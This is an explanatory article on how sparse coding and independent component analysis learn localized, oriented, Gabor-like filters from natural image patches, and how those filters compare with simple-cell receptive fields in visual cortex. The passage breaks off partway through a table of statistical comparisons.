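# Sparse coding, independent component analysis and the Gabor-like filters learned from natural images

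## Before 1996: why correlations between pixels did not explain edge-selective cells

Sparse coding and independent component analysis (ICA) are two methods a computer program can use to learn, from examples alone, a set of small patterns for describing data. When the examples are patches cut from photographs of natural scenes, both methods learn nearly the same patterns. Each is a short run of light and dark stripes confined to one spot, with one orientation and one scale. Many neurons at the first cortical stage of vision respond best to patterns of this kind, and similar ones appear in the first layers of artificial neural networks that learn to recognize objects. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published in 1996 by the Cornell University psychologists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, reported the first complete set learned from natural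 scenes. Their program contained no description of an edge and no data from a brain. How well the resemblance between the learned patterns and the neurons' preferred patterns explains the neurons depends on what one has to assume before the patterns appear. Researchers had already tried the most obvious assumption, that correlations between pixels would be enough, but they are not, for a reason that can be shown in about two lines of algebra.

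### The cells and their receptive fields

Signals from the eye pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each cell along the way has a receptive field, the part and pattern of the visual input that changes its response. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats round light and dark spots while recording from single cells in the visual cortex, but the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that they had spent hours on one cell when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their apparatus and the cell fired in a long burst. The edge of the slide had cast a faint line across the retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot.

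Hubel and Wiesel later distinguished "simple" cells from "complex" ones. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, lists their criteria for a simple cell: it has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions, it sums light over those regions roughly linearly, and the regions' effects cancel under diffuse light. Because the summation is nearly linear, a theorist can model the cell as a grid of weights.

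Three properties of these grids need explaining. They are localized, covering a small contiguous region. They are oriented, with excitatory and inhibitory strips running along one direction. They are also bandpass, meaning that the cell responds only to stripes within a limited range of widths. Engineers measure that range in octaves, or doublings of spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance). A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), gives the usual bandwidth of simple cells as one to two octaves.

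A single formula has all three properties. The Gabor function, after the physicist Dennis Gabor, is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, writes the vertical version as

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\left[\frac{x^2}{2(\Delta W)^2}+\frac{y^2}{2(\Delta L)^2}\right]\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\theta)$$

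Here $f$ is the spatial frequency of the grating and $\theta$ is its phase. At $\theta=0$ the function is symmetric, with a bright bar between dark flanks. A 90-degree phase shift turns it into a light-to-dark step. $\Delta W$ is the width of the envelope across the stripes. A wider envelope holds more stripes, so the function responds to a narrower band of frequencies. $\Delta L$ is the length of the envelope along the stripes, and a longer envelope narrows the range of orientations to which the function responds. Rotating the coordinates gives the function at any other angle.

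The Gabor function fits the receptive fields of real simple cells well, though not exactly. Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded from recordings in cats that it describes most spatial aspects of these fields reasonably accurately, and Ringach (2002) found the same in macaques. However, Field pointed out that many cells have frequency tuning that is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, which a Gabor function's is not, and Lindeberg prefers a family of functions built from derivatives of Gaussians. The choice between these formulas hardly matters for the question of why cortex has such cells, because a good fit describes a receptive field without explaining it.

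### Filters and basis functions

So far, "pattern" has meant both a filter and a basis function. A filter is a pattern of weights, one per pixel, and its output is the weighted sum of a patch's pixel values. Basis functions are patterns that add up to the patch when each is scaled by a coefficient. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of pixel values in a patch, then $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{s}$, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are the basis functions and $\mathbf{s}$ holds their coefficients. Filtering the patch gives $\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{x}$, where the rows of $W$ are the filters and $\mathbf{u}$ holds their outputs. When there are as many basis functions as pixels and none is redundant, the filters that recover the coefficients are the rows of $W=A^{-1}$.

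A filter and its basis function can look quite different. Suppose a patch has only two pixels and the basis functions are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Finding how much of $(1,0)$ the patch contains requires subtracting the second pixel from the first, so the filter is $(1,-1)$, a contrast detector, although the basis function is a single lit pixel. Filters and basis functions coincide, up to scale, only when the basis functions are at right angles to one another. A physiologist who maps a receptive field with small spots measures something closer to a filter.

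### What the code might be for

The idea that natural images might explain edge-selective cells dates from the early days of information theory. In 1954, the psychologist Fred Attneave proposed that perception serves to describe its input economically. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied this idea to neurons. He hypothesized that sensory relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's information capacity that the message leaves unused. He compared the recoding to the work of a newspaper editor, who asks whether each item is news or someone has already said it.

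Natural images contain a lot of redundant information. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) cites an experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to guess missing pixels in pictures with four bits per pixel. From their success rate, he estimated that each pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of new information.

As a theory of cortex, though, compression has trouble explaining why V1 has something like a billion neurons when the two human optic nerves contain only about two million fibers. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) accepted this point and withdrew his earlier emphasis on economy. He now thought a good code should make hidden redundancy obvious.

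Field had been close to that position since 1987. He proposed that cortex converts higher-order redundancy, the dependence between pixels, into first-order redundancy, a lopsided distribution in the output of each cell. In such a code, called a sparse code, most cells would be nearly silent most of the time and a few would respond strongly, with a different few for each image. Whether a code is sparse depends on the images as much as on the code, which Field showed with two artificial pictures. One was a scatter of dots covering 1 percent of the pixels. A pixel-by-pixel code describes it with very few active elements, while a Fourier transform, which describes a picture by sine waves that span all of it, uses nearly all of its elements. The other picture was a sum of ten gratings, for which the Fourier transform was the sparser code, using only ten of its 65,536 coefficients.

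Field then ran six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece through arrays of Gabor functions, varying the bandwidth while keeping the number of elements roughly constant. He measured how much of the image's variance the most active few percent of elements carried. The share peaked at bandwidths between about 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, near those of simple cells, with one image a possible exception. Field cautioned that six pictures prove nothing. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) repeated the exercise on 55 calibrated scenes, this time using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis also peaked at bandwidths that matched those of cortical cells.

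Even with 55 scenes, this result concerns only bandwidths. Field chose the Gabor shape himself (and, in 1987, a closely related logarithmic version) and used the scenes to determine its proportions. It was still unknown whether the same shape would emerge from the scenes if any shape were allowed. Testing this required a program that could learn the patterns freely.

### Principal components are waves

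Principal component analysis (PCA) was the standard tool for learning patterns from data. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to that, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. PCA also had some biological appeal, because simple versions of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together, perform it.

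For natural images one can work out the answer without a computer. The statistics of scenes are nearly the same at every position, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. In one dimension, call it $c(p-q)$ for pixels at $p$ and $q$. Now multiply the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency $k$:

$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{ikq}=e^{ikp}\sum_m c(m)\,e^{-ikm}$$

The sum on the right does not depend on $p$. The wave comes back multiplied by a constant, so it is an eigenvector, and the constant is the power of the images at frequency $k$. The borders of a small patch disturb this a little, but otherwise the principal components of natural scenes are sinusoids that fill the patch. Since power in natural scenes falls roughly as one over the square of frequency, PCA orders these sinusoids from coarse to fine.

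Olshausen and Field showed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural images. The components are not localized, and the great majority resemble no known cortical receptive field. A few of the leading ones look oriented, but they are mixtures of a small number of low frequencies. As a control, Olshausen and Field used images with the same amplitude spectrum as natural scenes (the same strength at each frequency) but with random phases (the positions of the waves relative to one another). These images look like cloudy noise and have no edges, yet their principal components looked identical to those of the photographs. The orientation that PCA finds in natural scenes therefore does not come from their edges.

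A sharp edge consists of many sine waves of different frequencies whose phases align at one place. Pairwise correlations determine only the power spectrum, which contains no phase information, so they do not capture this alignment. Field's 1987 paper gives a simpler example. In a picture of short line segments, if two neighboring points have equal brightness, a third point further along the line is likely to match them. This relationship involves three points, so pairwise correlations do not describe it.

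Olshausen and Field tested this on a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They recorded the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart and generated a new image with similar pair statistics, but the new image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of all nine pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the local line structure came back, even though the blocks covered a much smaller neighborhood.

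### The rotation that correlations leave free

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain why other methods based on correlations also fail, even without PCA's requirement that components be at right angles.

Suppose the aim is whitening: a set of filters $W$ whose outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels. The requirement is $WCW^{T}=I$, which rearranges to

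$$W^{T}W=C^{-1}$$

The data determine the product $W^{T}W$ but not $W$ itself. If $Q$ is any rotation, so that $Q^{T}Q=I$, then $(QW)^{T}(QW)=W^{T}Q^{T}QW=W^{T}W$, and the filters $QW$ whiten the data exactly as well as $W$. For the 12 × 12 patches that Bell and Sejnowski used, $W$ has 20,736 entries. The covariance imposes 10,440 independent constraints on them, and the remaining 10,296 degrees of freedom correspond to the choice of rotation.

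Filters that whiten the images can look very different from one another. Principal components rescaled to equal variance give filters that look like waves across the whole patch. Requiring the whitening matrix $W$ to be symmetric, a solution Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA, gives the opposite extreme. Each filter is then the same spot, one pixel wide with a surround of opposite sign, centered on a different pixel. Localized, oriented edge filters can also whiten the images, but correlations alone give no reason to prefer any of these solutions over the others.

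Correlations do help explain the early stages of vision. The spot-like filters roughly resemble the center-surround receptive fields of cells in the retina and the thalamic relay, and Simoncelli and Olshausen review several cases in which whitening, with an allowance for noise, predicts early visual responses well. They also mention models that derived cortex-like fields from covariances. Those models needed extra constraints, such as spatial locality or symmetry, and a model that assumes locality cannot explain why receptive fields are local.

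Whitening makes a Gaussian distribution the same in every direction, so no statistic of any order can distinguish one set of axes from another. Natural images, however, are not Gaussian. Simoncelli and Olshausen show a whitened photograph in which lines and contours are still plainly visible, although the correlations are gone. This remaining structure could determine the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined, and ICA is one method designed to use it.

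### The near misses

By the mid-1990s several groups had seen this and were training networks sensitive to more than correlations. Bell and Sejnowski briefly assess four attempts. Law and Cooper (1994) used the nonlinear Hebbian rule BCM and got receptive fields that were oriented and "somewhat localized", though it was hard to say what the nonlinearity contributed. Fyfe and Baddeley (1995) trained a network directly for high kurtosis and were mildly discouraged by the results; Baddeley later objected that the approach would favor filters only two pixels wide. Schmidhuber and colleagues (1996) trained each unit to be hard to predict from the others. Harpur and Prager (1996) used inhibitory feedback and learned oriented, non-orthogonal fields. Olshausen and Field counted this work as a replication of their own result when the network imposes sparseness, so it is more a parallel success than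 a failure.

Olshausen and Field noted that earlier methods had produced individual filters resembling simple cells, but none had produced a full set of localized, oriented, bandpass filters that spanned the image space, so that any patch could be rebuilt as a weighted sum of them. Without that last condition, a network can learn a few edge detectors and leave the rest of the image unrepresented.

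## 1996: Olshausen and Field learn a sparse code for natural images

Olshausen and Field charged their program for every part of a patch that it failed to describe, so it could not settle for a few edge detectors. Their model is the weighted sum of basis functions from before, written out pixel by pixel:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at pixel $(x,y)$. The coefficients $a_i$ change from patch to patch, while all patches share the same basis functions $\phi_i$.

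Olshausen and Field used information theory to argue for having few active coefficients. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. When coefficients depend on one another, their separate entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole set. A program that preserves the information in the patch while lowering the entropy of each coefficient must therefore reduce the dependence between them. A coefficient can have low entropy in many ways. Olshausen and Field chose a distribution with a sharp peak at zero because they conjectured, as Field had since 1987, that a sparse code suits natural images.

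### The cost of a description

The program minimizes a cost with two parts:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, where $\sigma$ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparseness. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of $S$ and got similar results with each.

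To see what the penalty does, take two coefficients, set $\sigma=1$, and compare the activity vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.707,0.707)$. They have the same length, because $0.707^2+0.707^2=1$, but the first puts all the activity on one coefficient. With $S=\log(1+x^2)$ the first costs $\log 2=0.693$ and the second $2\log 1.5=0.811$, so the sparser one wins. It also wins under the other two choices:

| $S(x)$ | cost of (1, 0) | cost of (0.707, 0.707) |
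|---|---|---|
| $\log(1+x^2)$ | 0.693 | 0.811 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 1.414 |
| $-e^{-x^2}$ | −1.368 | −1.213 |
| $x^2$ (for comparison) | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why the penalty cannot be the square. A sum of squares depends only on the length of the vector, which rotation does not change. A squared penalty would therefore leave the rotation undetermined, as correlations do.

### Two nested steps

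For each patch, the program first holds the basis functions fixed and lets the coefficients settle according to

$$\dot a_i=b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ absorbs a factor of 2 from the squared error. The term $b_i=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i I$ is the output of a filter with the same shape as basis function $i$, and it measures how well that function matches the patch. $C_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i\phi_j$ is the overlap between two basis functions. The last term pushes every coefficient toward zero.

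The overlap term makes units with similar basis functions inhibit each other. Suppose two basis functions have unit length and an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is an exact copy of the first. The matches are 1 and 0.8, so these alone would make both units very active. If we ignore the penalty for simplicity, the coefficients settle where $a_1+0.8a_2=1$ and $0.8a_1+a_2=0.8$, which gives $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$. The first unit accounts for the whole patch, and its inhibition of the second unit exactly cancels the second unit's match.

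Once the coefficients have settled, the program nudges the basis functions:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y)=\eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[\,I(x,y)-\hat I(x,y)\,]\big\rangle$$

Here $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. Each function moves toward the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its coefficient, so a function with a zero coefficient doesn't change. This is a form of Hebbian learning, and Olshausen and Field noted that a network with only local connections could carry out both steps.

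However, rescaling alone can lower the cost function. Doubling the length of every basis function and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, point out that without some control the basis functions would grow without limit and the penalty would stop working. The 1996 program prevented this by rescaling the functions as it learned, so that all coefficients kept equal variance.

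### Tests with known answers

The procedure does not produce Gabor functions from every kind of image. Olshausen and Field tested it on three sets of artificial images whose components they knew. They made the first set by switching on individual pixels independently, with strengths drawn from an exponential distribution. They made the second in the same way from gratings that filled the patch, and the third from overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random patterns, the program recovered the pixels from the first set, the gratings from the second and the Gabor functions from the third.

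The method recovered pixels and gratings, neither of which is a Gabor function, so it does not produce Gabor functions regardless of the data. It also recovered overlapping Gabor functions, which shows that it can find ingredients that are not at right angles to one another, as PCA cannot.

### The run on natural scenes

The real data were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first multiplied each spatial frequency $f$ by

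$$R(f)=f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4},\qquad f_0=200\ \text{cycles per picture}$$

The factor $f$ whitens the images by canceling the fall in amplitude toward high frequencies. Without it, the squared error would come mostly from coarse structure, so minimizing it would do little to capture fine detail. The exponential removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid introduces artifacts.

The program drew patches of 16 × 16 pixels from these pictures and learned 192 basis functions, using $S=\log(1+x^2)$ and starting from random values. It updated the functions after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations. Olshausen's page *Sparse coding simulation software* provides the code and both the whitened and raw images.

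Most of the resulting basis functions were localized, oriented and bandpass, though the low-frequency ones were not localized. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Because a filter can look quite different from its basis function, Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's response to a single spot at every position, as a physiologist might. The maps closely resembled the basis functions.

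The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in simple cells, and an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2. Both measures had a standard deviation of 0.5. The bandwidths are fairly close, but the learned functions are noticeably shorter relative to their width than real receptive fields.

The code also became sparser with training. The entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 bits with the random starting functions to 4.0, and kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10 percent of the image variance, so "preserving information" here means keeping about 90 percent of the variance in the filtered patches. The kurtosis of 7.0 before training shows that the penalty makes coefficients sparse even when the basis functions are random. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*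 also reports models that become less sparse as they learn. For both reasons, the shape of the functions is better evidence than the rise in kurtosis.

### Why edges lead to these functions

Olshausen and Field wrote that the result should not be surprising, given what natural images contain. If a single straight edge crosses a patch, a pixel code needs a coefficient for every pixel along the edge, at least 16, and a code of patch-wide sine waves also needs many. A basis function with the right position and orientation can represent most of the edge with one coefficient.

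The two steps of the algorithm explain how random patterns come to match edges. At the start, one function matches an edge slightly better than its neighbors do by chance. It becomes active and inhibits the functions that overlap with it. The learning rule then moves it toward the part of the edge it failed to reproduce, so it matches the next similar edge better. Once one function accounts for that kind of edge, little error remains to move the others toward it, and they drift toward other positions and orientations.

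Olshausen and Field argue that each function covers only about an octave because phases in natural images align only over a limited range of frequencies. Coarse and fine structure therefore vary partly independently, and separate functions for separate scales give a sparser description. If scenes consisted of ideal step edges, which align the phases of all frequencies, one would expect the functions to be very broadly tuned.

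### Are two objectives enough?

Olshausen and Field conclude in their 1996 paper that preserving information and keeping the code sparse "alone are sufficient" to account for the main spatial properties of simple-cell receptive fields. They mention two other substantial conditions in the preceding sentence, a linear code and natural images, and the filtering is a third.

In real images, near objects hide what is behind them, so the image is not a sum of its parts. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions*, compared a model that adds its components with an otherwise identical one that lets them occlude each other. Both learned many Gabor-like fields, but the fields as a whole differed significantly, and the occlusive model predicted a much sparser code. A model can therefore learn Gabor-like fields without assuming that components add linearly.

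The filtering matters more than one would think from the word "alone". Mairal and colleagues learned 256 basis functions from 400,000 natural patches, once after subtracting only the mean brightness of each patch and once after whitening. They got only Gabor-like functions with whitening, as in 1996, but a mixture of low-frequency patterns and localized Gabor-like ones without it. They also ran K-means, a simple clustering method that assigns each patch to the nearest of a set of templates. It found mostly coarse blobs until the patches were whitened, when it found Gabor-like patterns and some checkerboards. Olshausen (2001), in *Visual Systems*, defends whitening as a rough stand-in for what the retina does. That seems reasonable, but it makes whitening part of the explanation for the Gabor-like patterns.

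According to *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014), cutting images into separate patches also makes many of the learned functions shifted copies of one another, because the program treats each patch in isolation and must learn the same edge again at every position. Coding whole images, with each function available at every position, gives a more varied set that includes more than simple Gabor filters.

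The artificial tests already show that the learned functions depend on the choice of images. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, used this dependence to test the theory. They trained three sparse coding models on input that imitated six abnormal conditions in which experimenters had reared animals. In every condition, the learned fields changed much as the animals' receptive fields had. This supports the theory better than another match on normal scenes would, because the models had to reproduce the changes as well as the usual outcome.

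Even if all these conditions hold, the 1996 result shows that sparse coding is sufficient to produce Gabor-like fields, but it doesn't show that sparse coding is necessary. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) discusses simulations by Ingrosso and Goldt in which simple feedforward networks, and even a single artificial neuron, learned localized fields without an explicit sparseness criterion, though the training data had to be non-Gaussian. A sparseness penalty is one way to make a learner sensitive to higher-order statistics, and a cortex could have Gabor-like cells without using one.

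### More basis functions than dimensions

The 1996 algorithm allows an overcomplete set of functions, but the published run was barely overcomplete, if at all. It used 192 functions for 256 pixels, and the filter had removed some of the 256 dimensions. Olshausen later estimated that similarly filtered patches fill about three quarters of the input space, which would be about 192 dimensions here.

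Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined what changes when there are more basis functions than input dimensions. The basis functions are then no longer linearly independent, so infinitely many combinations of coefficients reproduce the same patch exactly, and the sparseness penalty determines which one is used. As a result, the coefficients are no longer a linear function of the image, although the image is still a linear function of the coefficients.

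A two-pixel patch is enough to show this. Suppose the basis functions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.707,0.707)$, the penalty on each coefficient is $|x|$, and reconstruction must be exact. The patch $(1,0)$ is then coded by the first function alone, with coefficient 1, and the patch $(0,1)$ by the second alone. The sum of the two patches is $(1,1)$. A linear code would add their coefficients, using both functions for a total penalty of 2. The sparse code instead uses only the diagonal function, with a coefficient and penalty of 1.414. The first unit is therefore more selective than its feedforward weights, because it is active for $(1,0)$ but not for $(1,1)$, even though $b_1=1$ in both cases.

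The same thing happens with full-sized patches. Lewicki and Sejnowski explain in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that with this penalty and an input of $L$ dimensions, at most $L$ coefficients are nonzero, so the program in effect picks different complete subsets of the functions for different patches. They also found that the 1996 learning method tended to break down when the set was highly overcomplete or the assumed noise was low, and they proposed a better approximation. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) used this approximation in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* to learn a complete set and one twice as large from the original ten images. Nearly all the functions in both sets were Gabor-like, and the larger set sampled positions, orientations and scales more densely.

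The 1997 paper proposed that this selective recruitment might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists observe in simple cells. Olshausen later compared the units' actual coefficients with those a linear filter would predict. The model suppressed weak responses and amplified strong ones, which is roughly what simple cells do as contrast rises. But he conceded that a fixed nonlinearity applied to each cell's output could have the same effect, and that telling the two apart would take more complicated experiments.

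Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe a testable difference between a sparse coding unit and a unit that applies a fixed function to its filter's output. If an image patch changes in a direction at right angles to the filter, the fixed-function unit's response stays the same. In a sparse coding network, the change may excite a competing unit, which then inhibits the first unit and lowers its response. They found this drop in nearly all the directions they tested that were relevant to natural images, and it grew as the network became more overcomplete.

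### Motion and complex cells

Olshausen and Field ended the 1996 paper with a list of things their model did not explain. One was direction selectivity, the preference of many simple cells for an edge moving one way over the same edge moving the opposite way. The model could not learn this from still photographs, which contain no motion. When Olshausen later trained an extended version on movies, it learned 96 functions of 8 × 8 pixels and five frames each, and the vast majority drifted in one direction over time.

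Complex cells are harder to explain with the 1996 model. They respond to an edge of the right orientation anywhere within a small region, whichever side is bright. A coefficient in the model cannot do this, because shifting a striped pattern by the width of one stripe reverses the coefficient's sign. Olshausen and Field left open whether the statistical dependencies their linear code did not remove could account for these cells.

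## 1997 to 2011: independent components, and the comparison with cells in visual cortex

Olshausen and Field optimized for sparse coefficients and expected this to reduce the dependence between them. Bell and Sejnowski, at the Salk Institute, instead started from Barlow's idea of a code without redundancy and looked for filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. They found that these outputs were also sparse.

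Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. Two outputs are independent when the value of one gives no information about the other. Uncorrelated outputs can still tend to be large in magnitude at the same moments, with signs that agree as often as they disagree, so that the magnitude of one helps predict the magnitude of the other.

### Maximizing the entropy of squashed outputs

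Bell and Sejnowski used the model $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{s}$ and sought filters $W$ whose outputs $\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{x}$ recover $\mathbf{s}$. Their program passes each output through an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which squashes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}}$$

It then adjusts $W$ to maximize the joint entropy of the squashed outputs. For two outputs this is

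$$H(y_1,y_2)=H(y_1)+H(y_2)-I(y_1,y_2)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero only when the outputs are independent. The squashing matters because without it the program could raise the entropy forever by making the outputs larger. Within a fixed range, an output has the most entropy when it takes every value equally often.

Maximizing the sum yields exactly independent outputs if such outputs exist and the squashing curve is the cumulative distribution of the sources. Nobody knew that distribution for images, so Bell and Sejnowski relied on their experience separating mixed voices, where the logistic curve had repeatedly worked for sources with sharper peaks and longer tails than a Gaussian. They acknowledged that they did not know exactly when the method might fail.

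Following the gradient of the entropy directly requires inverting a matrix at every step. Multiplying that gradient by $W^TW$, a modification that Amari, Cichocki and Yang had proposed under the name "natural gradient", removes the inversion and gives

$$\Delta W\propto\big[I+(1-2\mathbf{y})\,\mathbf{u}^T\big]W$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. The filters stop changing when the average of $(2y_i-1)u_j$ over patches is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 for every other pair. If $2y_i-1$ were a straight-line function of $u_i$, the condition for $i$ and $j$ would repeat the condition for $j$ and $i$, and the rule would only whiten the data. Because the function is curved, the two conditions differ for data that are not Gaussian. There is then a separate condition for every entry of $W$, which the covariance alone could not supply.

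### Why mixing makes outputs less sparse

A small example shows how non-Gaussian data fix the rotation that whitening leaves free. Take two independent sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with variance 1 and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and an excess kurtosis of 3. Rotating them by an angle $\theta$ gives the outputs

$$u_1=\cos\theta\,s_1+\sin\theta\,s_2,\qquad u_2=-\sin\theta\,s_1+\cos\theta\,s_2$$

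These are uncorrelated and have variance 1 at every angle, so second-order statistics cannot distinguish one angle from another. The excess kurtosis of each output, however, is

$$3\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

At $\theta=0$ the kurtosis is 3. At 45 degrees each fourth power is 1/4, so the kurtosis falls to 1.5. It returns to 3 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where each output again contains a single source. With Gaussian sources, the 3 in the formula becomes 0 and the kurtosis is zero at every angle, so ICA cannot separate them.

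### Edge filters from four photographs

Bell and Sejnowski cut 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. They whitened the patches with the symmetric filter, which left the program little to learn except a rotation. They then trained it with 30 passes through the data. Random starting filters and unwhitened patches gave similar results, but more slowly.

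Most of the resulting 144 filters were localized and oriented. Bell and Sejnowski's shorter account of the run, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, roughly sorts them into 106 oriented filters, 37 small checkerboards and one filter for overall brightness. The mean excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04, compared with 4.5 for symmetric whitening and 3.74 for PCA. All three sets of filters decorrelate the same images, so the difference in kurtosis comes from the rotation. But even the spots from whitening and the patch-wide waves from PCA gave clearly non-Gaussian outputs, which matters for a later objection.

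The basis functions were oriented, but unlike those of 1996, they extended across the patch like long edges. The whitening causes this. If $W_Z$ is the whitening filter and $W$ the learned rotation, the basis functions are the columns of $W_Z^{-1}W^T$. Each is a localized pattern blurred by the inverse of the whitening, which restores the strong low frequencies of the original photographs.

The filters also clustered at high spatial frequencies, which Bell and Sejnowski attributed to fine filters being small, so that it takes more of them to cover a patch. They also conceded that the filters with the highest kurtosis were mostly very thin edge detectors, which partly supported Baddeley's warning about two-pixel filters.

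When they ran the same program on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the basis functions became localized Gabor-like patches at several scales, much like those of 1996. So part of the difference between the two results came from how the images were prepared.

### One probability model behind both methods

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that sparse coding can be understood as maximum-likelihood estimation, meaning a search for the basis functions that make the observed patches most probable. This gave it a formal connection to Bell and Sejnowski's method. Lewicki and Olshausen set out the common framework in detail. Suppose that a patch is $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{s}$ plus Gaussian noise. Its probability is then

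$$P(\mathbf{x}\mid A)=\int P(\mathbf{x}\mid A,\mathbf{s})\prod_i P(s_i)\,d\mathbf{s}$$

This product is the prior, the model's distribution over the coefficients before it is given a patch. The prior is factorial, meaning that it treats the coefficients as independent. It is also sparse if each $P(s_i)$ has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

Sparse coding approximates the integral by the peak value of its integrand. The integrand's negative logarithm is a squared error plus $-\sum_i\log P(s_i)$, which is the 1996 cost function with $-\log P$ as the penalty $S$. The penalty $|x|$ corresponds to a Laplace distribution and $\log(1+x^2)$ to a Cauchy distribution. Using only the peak ignores the integrand's width around it, and Lewicki and Olshausen attribute the extra rescaling step in the 1996 program to this approximation.

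ICA is the case with no noise and as many basis functions as input dimensions. Only one set of coefficients, $\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{x}$, can then produce a given patch, and the integral reduces to

$$\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid A)=\log|\det W|+\sum_i\log P(u_i)$$

The average of this over patches equals the entropy of the squashed outputs, apart from a constant, if $P$ is the slope of the squashing curve. Choosing the logistic curve therefore means assuming a mildly sparse prior, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2. The term $\log|\det W|$ prevents the program from shrinking all the filters to zero.

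If the data are white and $W$ is a rotation, that term is zero, and the program only has to find the rotation with the sparsest outputs. With a Laplace prior, it minimizes the average absolute output. In the two-source example, that average is 0.707 when the sources are separate and 0.75 when they are mixed at 45 degrees. Hyvärinen (2014) writes that for images, ICA is sparse coding. The agreement between the filters from the 1996 and 1997 programs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the programs were based on unrelated theories.

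Sparse coding still differs from ICA in that it can use an overcomplete set of basis functions and can leave out directions in which the images hardly vary. Its network has to settle on coefficients for each patch, while ICA computes them with one matrix multiplication. ICA's learning rule is less local, since each weight changes according to a sum over all the outputs. Bell and Sejnowski regarded this as a possible objection to ICA as a model of cortex. Neither method guarantees independent outputs, and for natural images there may be no linear filters that produce them.

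### 4,212 photographs and the macaque

Bell and Sejnowski relied on a general resemblance between their filters and simple cells. In 1998, van Hateren and van der Schaaf tested this resemblance against distributions of measured properties in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They took 4,212 calibrated photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive pictures, and they repeated it on up to 160 different subsets. They used an algorithm by Hyvärinen and Erkki Oja that can find filters whose outputs have either maximum or minimum kurtosis. On these images it found only maxima.

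They compared the cells with the filters, not the basis functions. The measurements came from two groups that had recorded simple cells in macaques, De Valois and colleagues in 1982 and Parker and Hawken in 1988. For each property, a chi-squared test asked whether the two histograms could be the same:

| Property | Test result | Freedom in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | p > 0.26 | no free scale |
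| Orientation tuning bandwidth | p > 0.18 | no free scale |
| Receptive field length | p > 0.68 | length axis stretched to fit |
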